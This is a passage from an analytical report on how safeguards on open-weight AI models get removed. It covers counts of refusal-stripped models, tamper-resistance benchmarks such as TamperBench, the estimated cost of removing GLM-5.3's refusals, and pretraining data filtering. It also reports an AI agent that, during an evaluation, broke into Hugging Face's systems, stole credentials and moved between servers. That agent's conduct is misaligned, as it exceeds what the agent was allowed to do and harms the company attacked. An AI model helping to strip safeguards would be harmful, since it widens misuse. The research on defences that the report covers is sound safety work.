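The growth still looks real. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 original altered models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after an automated tool appeared that November. NPR also reports a tenfold rise since 2024. Neither source compares the increase with the growth of Hugging Face as a whole, which may account for some of it.

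A model that its maker advertises as unrestricted might still refuse many requests. Sokhansanj tested this by giving 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. The altered models complied, fully or in part, 80.0% of the time, against 19.2% for the unaltered ones. GPT-5 graded the answers, and on a sample of 300 it agreed almost perfectly with Sokhansanj's own judgement about whether a model had complied. The 20 altered models were not a random sample, because the selection favoured large and recent ones within each model family. But a gap of about 60 points is too large to be an accident of selection, and it makes it more credible that the repository counts reflect working removals.

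Most of the altered models are small. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, and 41% of the repositories in the 10a Labs study fell between 3 and 8 billion. Models of that size run on a good laptop. Sokhansanj found that small altered models can be as willing to comply as large ones, but they are much less capable than the leading open-weight models. The counts therefore don't measure how many people run the most capable open-weight models with refusals removed, which is the figure that would matter most for serious misuse.

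10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications built with altered models, the closest any of these studies comes to counting whole agent stacks. It found 1,643 that include, recommend or default to such a model. About 37% were general chatbots, 16% were security tools and another 16% were document-processing programs. The classifier labeled 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. That rise began before the automated tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to altered models becoming easier to install.

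The 25% figure is rough. One AI model made every classification, and the researchers did not measure how often it was wrong. People with criminal plans also have an obvious reason not to publish their code, while hobbyists who enjoy shocking names have no such reason. The share could therefore overstate or understate malicious use, and it does not measure how many people run each program.

### The count that is missing

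None of these studies measures how many deployers start with an agent stack whose safeguards work and later run it without them, which is the figure most needed to answer the question of wrapper removal. Forks, which are copies of a project that other people develop separately, would be the natural place to look. A researcher could take a popular agent program that has an approval prompt and a sandbox, follow its public forks for a year, and record each one in which somebody disabled or deleted either safeguard.

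The repository studies come close to measuring how often safeguards are removed but, for sensible reasons, do not do so. Madatha identified 653 forks but used that information to keep duplicates from inflating the count. Kapner and colleagues dropped 65 repositories as duplicates or derived copies and examined the rest at a single point in their history. Dai and colleagues likewise analysed one fixed version of each program. 10a Labs found applications with more than 1,800 forks among them, but reported the forks as a sign of interest in the applications and did not investigate them further.

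Even a good study of public forks would give only a minimum for how often safeguards are removed, because a small firm can turn off its approval prompt by changing a setting on its own server, without publishing anything. A survey of firms that run local agents, or an audit of a random sample, would give a better estimate, though firms that have switched safeguards off might not volunteer.

The available figures don't support a reliable estimate of how often safeguards are removed, or show whether removal is rare or widespread. The 0.11% from the Ollama scan is based on running machines but covers only one kind of prompt. UpGuard's one in five concerns permissions for agents that mostly use a hosted model. The share of altered models on Hugging Face is a share of files, and one file may have a single user or many thousands.

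### Why people remove safeguards

Some people remove safeguards to do harm. NPR reports that a user on a cybercrime forum asked how to get round a model's refusals in order to make scam calls, and another user recommended the automated tool. It also reports that a person in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an altered model to research explosives. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's finding that people who generate sexual abuse images of children prefer open models because they work offline, without moderation. These anecdotes show that the danger is real, but not what share of removals are meant to do harm.

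Other reasons for removing safeguards are legitimate. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails help with security research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, of a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, said that police might use one to simulate possible attacks. The developer of the automated tool makes a more political argument. He objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable, and thinks that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. Even if he is wrong, many people who download these models don't want to hurt anyone.

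The best-documented legitimate case involves Hugging Face. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into part of the company's internal systems, stole credentials and moved between clusters of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff tried to reconstruct the attack by using AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face says those safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

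The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on Hugging Face's own servers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company. When Hugging Face published its account on July 16, it did not know which model had carried out the attack. Five days later, OpenAI announced that two of its own models were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). OpenAI (2026) describes the break-in as a security incident during a model evaluation.

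Hugging Face's account does not mention altering GLM-5.2, so it does not show that the company removed safeguards from the model. The company avoided other companies' safeguards by switching to a model it could run itself. GLM-5.2 has its own safeguards, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found signs that the model resists attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open-weight models the agency had tested. NIST added that self-hosting users can still circumvent such safeguards. Hugging Face apparently did not need to, because the model did the work when asked.

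Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a capable local model before they need one, but it says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. That second point is more persuasive because the company makes its money from open models and benefits when they look useful. The small firm might reasonably follow the same advice. If somebody broke into its server, it would want a model that could read the attacker's commands, and it would be even less likely than Hugging Face to persuade a provider to make an exception in time.

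Letting providers verify who is asking might reduce this kind of demand. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* argues that the hosted models were capable of the analysis, and that the providers refused because they couldn't check who was making the request. If Hugging Face could have proved that the logs came from its own systems and that its security team was asking, a provider might have allowed that one use. OpenMined is a non-profit that develops technology for this sort of proof, so it has a stake in this explanation, but the explanation fits the facts Hugging Face reported. Such proof would help people who remove or avoid safeguards because refusals block legitimate work. It would help less if a deployer also needs its data to stay on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, and not at all if the deployer doesn't want to say what the work is.

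## Refusals and tamper-resistant training in the weights

People who publish altered models are mostly removing the tendency to refuse that the developer trained into the weights. Late in training, the developer shows the model many harmful requests paired with refusals and adjusts the weights until refusing becomes the likely response. The same weights produce everything else the model writes, so every copy includes this safeguard, whether or not the deployer wants it. If the small firm's administrator deleted the whole wrapper, the coding model would probably still decline a plain request to write ransomware.

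The firm also owns the weights and can retrain them. Researchers have spent several years looking for training methods that make refusals hard to train away, or that remove the harmful ability itself. Outside tests suggest that these methods protect a model much less than their designers first reported.

### Why a refusal is a thin layer

A model picks up most of its knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text from trillions of words and parts of words. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that support this, and add that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Safety training, which comes later and is far shorter, changes how the model tends to respond to harmful requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place.

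The speed with which safety training can be removed is good evidence for this picture. Each step of fine-tuning makes a small adjustment to the weights after a batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, testers have consistently undone state-of-the-art safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps. That is far too few to teach a model organic chemistry, so if the altered model answers a question about it competently, most of the knowledge must have been there already.

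### What tamper-resistant training tries to achieve

A developer could make a model perfectly safe by making it useless, so any sensible goal has to include ordinary ability. One way to write the goal down is to define the cost of the cheapest successful tampering:

*C(w)* = the smallest *c(t)* for which *H(w′)* ≥ *h* and *U(w′)* ≥ 0.9 × *U(w)*

Here *w* is the weights that the developer publishes, *t* is a way of tampering with them, and *w′* is the resulting model. *c(t)* measures the data, computing power and skill that the tampering takes. *H* measures how much harmful help a model gives, and *h* is the level that the developer considers dangerous. *U* measures ordinary ability, such as the share of exam questions that the model answers correctly. The developer looks for weights that maximize *C(w)* while keeping *U(w)* close to its value without the protection.

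The condition on *U(w′)* excludes models that comply with every request but have lost most of their competence, since those pose little threat. The figure of 0.9 is a judgement about how much loss of competence a misuser would tolerate.

*C(w)* is a minimum over every possible way of tampering, including ways nobody has thought of yet. A tester can try only some of them, so the lowest value they find is an upper limit on *C(w)*. If every attempt fails, the attempts may just have been poor. Researchers can therefore overrate their own defence in good faith, by training against the kinds of tampering they have in mind and then testing against much the same kinds. Casper and colleagues note that several leading methods trained against only a narrow class of tampering.

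Studies often report the effort needed to undo this training as a number of fine-tuning steps, which is a poor proxy for the data, computing power and skill required. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also think it is unclear whether needing suitable training data would slow anyone down much. Skill is harder to measure, but it is probably getting easier to obtain, because coding agents can now do much of the engineering that used to need a specialist.

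### The claims of 2024

Research groups published many of the best-known defences around 2024. Most belong to one of these families:

- Tamper-resistant fine-tuning. The developer simulates tampering during training and favours weights that stay safe afterwards. A method called TAR is the usual example.
- Robust unlearning. The developer tries to erase harmful knowledge, or to disrupt the internal activity that turns it into an answer, so that the model has less to give once its refusals are gone. "Circuit breakers" work on the internal activity.
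- Self-degrading models. The developer arranges the weights so that harmful fine-tuning also damages the model's general ability. SDD, which ZiXuan Chen and colleagues published in 2025, is one example.

A self-degrading model is designed so that when *H* in the formula rises, *U* falls with it. This is attractive because the misuser would have to rebuild the general ability that made the model worth stealing. A less common approach teaches the model false information about dangerous procedures. Casper and colleagues report that this still has trouble generalising to new questions and can disturb other things the model has learned.

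When other researchers tested tamper-resistant defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, though developers had often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples. Casper and colleagues still gave several hundred steps as the state of the art in March 2026. Methods that lasted longer tended to remove much of the model's general knowledge and fluency.

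Part of the trouble was that each group tested its defence in its own way. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared the original evaluations of four well-known defences and found no shared standard, so it was impossible to say which defence was best. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

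### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues built a common test to replace this patchwork. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were ordinary releases, and the other five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had applied various defences.

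The test includes nine kinds of tampering. Two train the model on harmless data, as an ordinary customiser would, and six train it on harmful data in various forms. The last changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. For each model and kind of tampering, the team ran a search of 40 trials and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's ordinary ability by no more than a tenth.

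The harm score, StrongREJECT, runs from 0 to 1 and rises when an answer complies, gives specifics and is convincing. The ability score came from 560 questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam that covers many subjects. When the team ignored the limit on lost ability and maximised only the harm score, one Qwen model's exam result fell from 59% to 18%, so the model would have looked dangerous even though it was of little use.

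Even with that limit, all 21 models failed. Each model's worst harm score was above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harm scores, but by less.

Ordinary post-training had no consistent effect on how well a model resisted tampering. After tampering, post-trained Qwen models were somewhat less harmful than their base models, while post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful than theirs. Hossain and colleagues traced the Llama 3 result to better answers, since the post-trained and base models refused at similar rates. Training that makes a model more helpful can evidently make the tampered version more helpful too.

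Two of the five ready-made defences did a little better than the rest:

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Exam score before tampering | Average harm score after harmless fine-tuning | Worst harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | about 45% | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| CRL, an extension of circuit breakers | about 45% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| TAR | about 18% | Not reported in the main results | 0.76 |

TAR lowered the worst score the most, but the model had lost more than half of its exam score before anyone tampered with it. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Few deployers would choose such a model over an undefended one, so TAR would protect few of the models in use.

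CRL is more relevant to the small firm. It did almost nothing against deliberate tampering, but it reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning without lowering the exam score. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its house coding style might keep more of the refusals if it starts with a model protected this way. It would still be wise to retest the refusals after each round of fine-tuning.

The team also applied seven defences itself to each of three models, and none resisted the full set of attacks while preserving ability. Two of them cut the Llama models' exam scores to between 7% and 9%, about the level of guessing, and the average harm score after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. Four others, including SDD, left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the three models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the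 other two.

Defences worked better against mild tampering. Against a short round of fine-tuning in which only a small share of the data was harmful, one defence reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on a Llama model. The team had tuned the defence against this particular attack, which makes it look more effective than it is. Still, something similar might happen to the small firm if a few bad examples slipped into its training data, and this result suggests that a defence could help. The same defences failed against the stronger version of the attack, with harm scores of at least 0.82.

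The February 2026 version of *TamperBench*, by Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, named Triplet as a leading defence. The final version, which the team presented in August, no longer singles out this method, which it apparently calls CRL, and concludes that current defences largely fail. Hossain was more cautious in University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, saying that today's defences "don't yet appear strong enough to guarantee" that a released model stays safe. The team does not want developers to stop releasing weights, and Sirisha Rambhatla, a senior member, called open-weight models essential to research and accountability.

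The main results cover models far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, although shorter tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters produced harm scores of 0.86 to 0.93. StrongREJECT grades text, so a high score does not prove that the instructions would work if followed. TamperBench also does not quantify *C(w)*. A search of 40 trials was enough to beat every model tested, which suggests that *C(w)* is low, but a developer who wanted to know how much protection a defence provides would need the data, computing power and skill counted separately.

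*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that safeguards built to resist fine-tuning can also fail without any change to the weights.

### The price of removing GLM-5.3's refusals

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, having trained it specifically to find software vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). According to Baptista and Chen's Reuters report that month, Z.ai said it had built systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the trained refusals are sure to be in the weights that people download, because screening and monitoring normally belong to the wrapper.

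Anthropic's security researchers published their own tests in September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers concluded that Z.ai had released the model "without meaningful safeguards", and that this significantly increases what malicious hackers can do. They acknowledged that defenders can use the same abilities to secure their systems.

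*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026), a commentary by a writer who usually argues for running models locally, reports Anthropic's figures for the cost of removing a model's refusals. The researchers used about 2,200 GPU hours, worth roughly $4,400. The original model had refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, and the altered copy refused between 2% and 12%. Its score on science questions did not drop. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 GPU hours, or $1,200.

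The difference between the two estimates shows roughly how much computing time skill saves. If Anthropic is right, an experienced team could have avoided nearly three quarters of it. The dollar figures cover only computing time, so an inexperienced group would also have to count the cost of its own labour. Even so, a small business could afford the total, and the expense would be minor for a criminal group that hopes to extort a hospital.

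These costs are much higher than the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues mention, but the figures don't conflict. Theirs is a rough illustration of what a fine-tuning run may cost, while GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware and Anthropic's total seems to include some of the cost of learning how to do the work. A larger model appears to cost more to alter, but it also costs more to run, so the people who can run it are already those most able to pay to alter it.

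As Vonk points out, Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells access to closed models and competes with Z.ai. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with its own models, and Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks did not succeed against safeguarded Claude models. Vonk attributes this partly to Anthropic keeping the Claude weights private and not permitting some of the techniques through its service. The comparison is therefore good evidence that hosting protects a model, but it does not show that Claude's refusals would last longer than GLM-5.3's if someone had a copy of the weights.

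The phrase "without meaningful safeguards" is also slightly overstated. Z.ai says it held the weights back for two weeks after the launch to finish testing and strengthening its protections, and an unaltered copy does refuse most plainly harmful requests. Those refusals offer some protection against a careless or impulsive user. Against a deployer willing to spend a few thousand dollars, Anthropic's description is fair. That price is credible because it fits the general pattern in TamperBench, whose researchers don't sell a closed model.

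### Whether "enough fine-tuning" settles the matter

Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. This is very likely true, but the more useful question is how much is enough. The statement applies equally to a refusal that can be removed for $1,200 and to a hypothetical safeguard that would cost a billion dollars to remove. With enough training, a deployer can also build a dangerous model from random weights, without downloading anything.

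If a defence made recovering a harmful ability cost as much as training the whole model again, the published weights would give a misuser no head start on that ability. Anyone who could afford to recover it could also afford to train an equivalent model without the download. Such a safeguard would be very effective, even though it runs entirely on the deployer's machines.

In practice, even the best defence probably can't make misuse as expensive as training a model from scratch. A misuser who wants help with one kind of attack doesn't need to teach a model grammar, arithmetic and French again. They could start from the same model, or from another open model without the defence, and teach it only the missing part. A self-degrading model is designed to block the first route by making its general ability collapse as well, but it can't block the second.

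How much there is to teach depends on the ability. A specialised laboratory procedure may require a lot of specific knowledge that a general model doesn't need. Hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, and a model that could not read code closely enough to find a flaw would be bad at coding. For abilities like hacking, a developer may be unable to raise *C(w)* much without lowering *U(w)*.

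The barrier also shrinks with time, because better methods and cheaper chips reduce the cost of all training, including harmful training. If that cost fell by a factor of three each year, a safeguard that took $1 million to remove today would take about $37,000 after three years. A downloaded copy keeps only the protection it had at release. A tamper-resistant model would therefore delay misuse, and the value of the delay depends on what others do in the meantime, such as whether software companies fix the flaws that the model could find.

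Current methods fall far short of this. Casper and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether developers can make a model resistant enough to tampering to create a meaningful barrier. They suggest applying the methods for longer or during pretraining, and training against a wider range of tampering. They acknowledge that there may be fundamental limits on how deeply late training can suppress what a model learned earlier. Developers who leave the knowledge out of the training data don't need to suppress it later.

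### One altered copy serves everyone

The cost of removing a model's refusals matters only to a deployer that has to pay it. Once one person has published an altered model, everyone else only has to find and download a copy. If a copy cost $4,400 to make and a thousand people use it, the average is $4.40 each, though the first person pays all of it. According to Vonk, modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

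A defence therefore has to cost more to remove than the most determined person who would publish the model is willing to spend. Raising the price from $1,200 to $12,000 would deter many individuals, but it would make almost no difference overall if one enthusiast were still willing to pay it and share the model. The many free copies already online suggest that some people do this work without expecting payment.

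A safeguard can protect against ordinary misusers even if the richest attackers can remove it. An intelligence agency or a large criminal group that had spent $10 million on altering a model would have good reasons to keep the result private, since publishing it would help rivals and draw attention to the group itself. If a safeguard cost more to remove than any likely publisher could afford, it could keep the ability it blocks away from most people even after a few organisations had removed it. This protection would be fragile, because a leak from one of those organisations would end it, but it is still much easier to achieve than a safeguard that nobody can remove.

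Someone who downloads a shared copy still needs hardware that can run it, which for GLM-5.3 means renting or owning data-centre machines. They also have to trust a stranger's work. Casper and colleagues warn that when models pass through many hands, any one person has a chance to insert harmful behaviour, including hidden behaviour that appears only in certain conditions. A careless criminal might run a copy sabotaged in this way, so a careful one might prefer to pay for a private alteration.

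None of this helps the developer much with a popular model. Somebody has to remove the refusals again from each new release, but for GLM-5.3 that happened within days of its release. The small firm can get an unrestricted version of a well-known model without hiring anyone, learning how the alteration works or needing anyone else's agreement. If it keeps the original, it will be because the refusals suit it or because a customer, an insurer or a court might one day ask which version it was running.

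## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can keep dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, rather than training the model to refuse. Suppose the small firm's model came from a developer that had removed all text about making viruses more dangerous. The administrator could delete the wrapper and train away every refusal. The model would then answer questions on that subject, but its answers would be poor.

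When dangerous knowledge is left out of the training data, a deployer that wants the ability has to supply that knowledge instead of just switching off a check. The control therefore works only if the knowledge is hard to find or teach, and only while no comparable model already has it. The UK AI Security Institute considers training data curation and audits with full access to the weights the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models.

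### How a filtering pipeline works

A modern pretraining dataset contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to sort them in stages. The research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford collaborated on the project, which aimed to prevent a model from learning biology relevant to weapons.

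1. **Flag documents cheaply.** A language model drew up a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology. A simple word search then flagged every document that contained at least two of them. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed without further review.
2. **Review the flagged documents.** A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 examples, scored each flagged document for hazardous content. A vet's leaflet on bird flu might contain two of the terms and still pass.
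3. **Remove or replace.** The researchers dropped documents that scored too high. In one version they filled the gap with documents that the classifier had cleared, to keep the share of scientific text about the same.
4. **Train.** They trained each model from scratch, using as much text as for an unfiltered comparison model.
5. **Test.** They measured both the hazardous knowledge and ordinary abilities.

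The classifier used about 0.83% as much computing power as training did, because it read only the flagged documents. Fixing a mistake can take much more. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words and parts of words). The strictest filter dropped every flagged document without using the classifier. It removed 8.4% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a short final stage with more specialised text. A milder filter used the classifier in the final stage and removed only 5.0% of the documents there.

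The main test was WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also built a harder version, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The models trained on filtered data scored no better than chance on the harder version, and the researchers saw no loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

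They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with defences added after training. Those defences were circuit breakers, with and without a further round of training against simulated attacks.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breakers |
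|---|---|---|
| Hazardous multiple-choice questions | Scored below the unfiltered model | Scored lower still |
| After fine-tuning on harmless text | Hazardous knowledge did not return | Protection quickly failed |
| After fine-tuning on hazardous biology | Resisted up to 10,000 steps | Failed much sooner |
| Questions with the answer in an attached passage | Answered well | Mostly could not use the passage |
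| Attached passage and hazardous fine-tuning together | Failed | Failed |

The second row matters most to the small firm, since fine-tuning on its own code would not teach the model virology.

The models were small by current standards. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50% on the original test, so the models were weaker than others of their size. None had the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. The researchers also say that other kinds of tampering would probably recover more knowledge than theirs did.

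### What the missing knowledge costs

Each run of ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $70 at the $2 per GPU hour implied by Anthropic's figures for GLM-5.3. The fine-tuning text was less than a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not very much fine-tuning, and that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands.

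O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the real obstacle. WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests, which cover more than biology. O'Brien and colleagues infer that good training material on one subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert help. Material on real weapons might be harder to assemble than the harmless substitute they used. As a precaution, they did not publish the documents their filter removed.

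The inference is plausible, but it depends on how much effort it takes to assemble such a dataset. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet understand how that effort affects what a model learns from the data. As with altered models, the work also falls mainly on whoever does it first, because that person could share the material and others could reuse it on every later filtered model.

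A deployer doesn't have to restore the missing knowledge if another developer has released an equally capable model without filtering its training data. Filtering by only one developer therefore gives rather little protection. The protection grows as other developers filter too and the older, unfiltered models fall behind newer ones in capability.

### Filtering words instead of documents

OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from short French phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, use this example to explain why filtering whole documents is imprecise, since a developer must either keep a stray hazardous passage or throw away the harmless text around it. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, either by replacing flagged tokens with a blank marker or by leaving them visible but not training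 the model to predict them.

Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few for any truly dangerous ability, so they removed medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the rest of biology. The largest model trained with blank markers predicted medical articles no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Models trained with token filtering also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

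The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned. A deployer would care more about how hard it would be to teach the model medicine later, which the figure does not measure. On that question, Rathi and Radford found filtering ten times as resistant to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method, similar to the advantage reported in Deep Ignorance.

Filtering also had a larger effect on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in protein-sequence models, which developers usually release with open weights. In models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters, removing viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on viral proteins, especially in the larger models, but not on other proteins.

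The trend is encouraging, but it would have to hold at much larger scales. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 1,500 times as many as Rathi and Radford's largest model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which can learn from fewer examples, will need more thorough filtering.

Developers may be able to do more than filter the training data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary pretraining on filtered text with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed over 20 times as much medical fine-tuning to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. Stronger suppression also removes some of the model's other knowledge, though this trade-off improved with model size. The method is related to the tamper-resistant training that developers apply to finished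 models, but it is used during pretraining, where it seems to work much better.

### Why gpt-oss points the other way

Anthropic also reported success with filtering in 2025. According to the UK AI Security Institute, the filtering reduced harmful capabilities while keeping beneficial ones. OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss that year was less encouraging. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material from the pretraining data, and cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

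To see what effect the halving had, they compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model that performed about as well on general tests and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini on biology, though it should have done worse if the cut had worked.

Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the success of filtering may depend on how a developer does it. That seems right, because halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject. If a hundred documents mention a fact, about fifty still mention it after the halving, and a large model can easily learn a fact from fifty documents. The comparison also tests the halving more than the hazard filter, and the two models may differ in other ways.

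Because halving the biology data made so little difference, Wallace and colleagues conclude that a misuser may not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more of it. This is mildly reassuring, but it is true because the model already has most of the knowledge the data could add, so it hardly supports this way of filtering.

### Knowledge supplied in a document

Filtering removes facts from the model, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did poorly from memory but well when the prompt included the abstract. This seriously limits how well filtering works for agents, since the firm's agent can already search files and could easily search the web.

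O'Brien and colleagues' test shows that a model trained on filtered data can still find an answer in a paragraph it is given. This may matter less than it first appears because, as they note, a person who can give a model a search tool can also use the tool directly, so the model adds less. But a model can also explain a paper to somebody who would not have understood it. The test does not measure how much that matters, because the questions were designed to be trivial for a non-expert with the abstract. Applying several difficult papers to a practical problem is much harder, and missing background knowledge might matter a great deal there.

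Circuit breakers made the models worse at using hazardous passages, so combining them with data filtering helps against a deployer that doesn't change the weights. No combination of defences withstood a deployer that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

### Attitudes, narrow topics and hacking

Filtering has worked best for large bodies of technical knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that removing entire fields of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, while removing text that displays an attitude, such as toxicity, does not. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

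Their explanation is that a laboratory procedure consists of precise facts found in relatively few documents, whereas an insult needs only ordinary words and a willingness to use them. A model may also need to have seen some abuse to recognise and decline it. The same does not seem to be true of technical knowledge, since Rathi and Radford found that models filtered with their method learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did.

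Casper and colleagues say that very narrow topics are difficult too. A likely reason is that a model that has learned the rest of a field can learn the missing part from only a little more information. It might even infer some of that part from what it already knows. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved.

Computer security may be the hardest case because it overlaps with ordinary programming. If a developer removed every description of how attackers break in, the small firm's coding model would overlook holes in the firm's own software. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities as closely intertwined as these.

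### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried this on a leading model in October 2026, removing cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. It also tested a version trained with that material included. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results of Moonshot's in-house test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws.

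| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it was still far better at hacking than K3. K3.1 Pro scored 57 points higher than K3 without the cuts, and the released version scored 48 points higher.

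Timing is probably part of the explanation. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on Moonshot's announcement, reports that the company removed security material from two late stages of training, mid-training (continued pretraining on selected data) and reinforcement learning (in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success). The new model started from the same base as K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. In Deep Ignorance, by contrast, the data was filtered from the start of pretraining.

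But late filtering cannot be the whole explanation, because K3 had the same early training and solved only a third of the tasks. Most of the improvement came from later training, on data that had already been filtered. Some security material may have got through, but the simpler explanation is that general coding practice also makes a model better at hacking. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, reports that Moonshot deliberately retained general coding skills, as any company selling a coding model would. A developer could probably lower the score further only by giving up some of those skills.

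The test may slightly understate the effect. Maier says each model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts at each task. With this help, a strong model can solve most tasks with or without specialist training, so a harder test might show a clearer difference between the two versions.

Moonshot's stated aim was only that open weights should not "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind the best closed models. By Moonshot's own figures, the cuts also put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten. They therefore hardly constrain a misuser, who can download DeepSeek's model and get a higher score without restoring anything.

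The before-and-after scores don't show how hard the cuts would be to reverse. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits how many people could try. But few of those people would have much reason to try, because the model can already do 81% of the tasks.

### Modules that a developer could hold back

Filtering deprives everyone of the knowledge, including hospitals and security teams with a good use for it. Some researchers would rather let the model learn the material in a part that a developer can remove. Rathi and Radford describe one such method, gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Shilov and colleagues developed in 2025. From the start of training, it tries to steer what the model learns from marked text into a chosen set of weights. The developer could then delete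 those weights from the public version and keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted customers.

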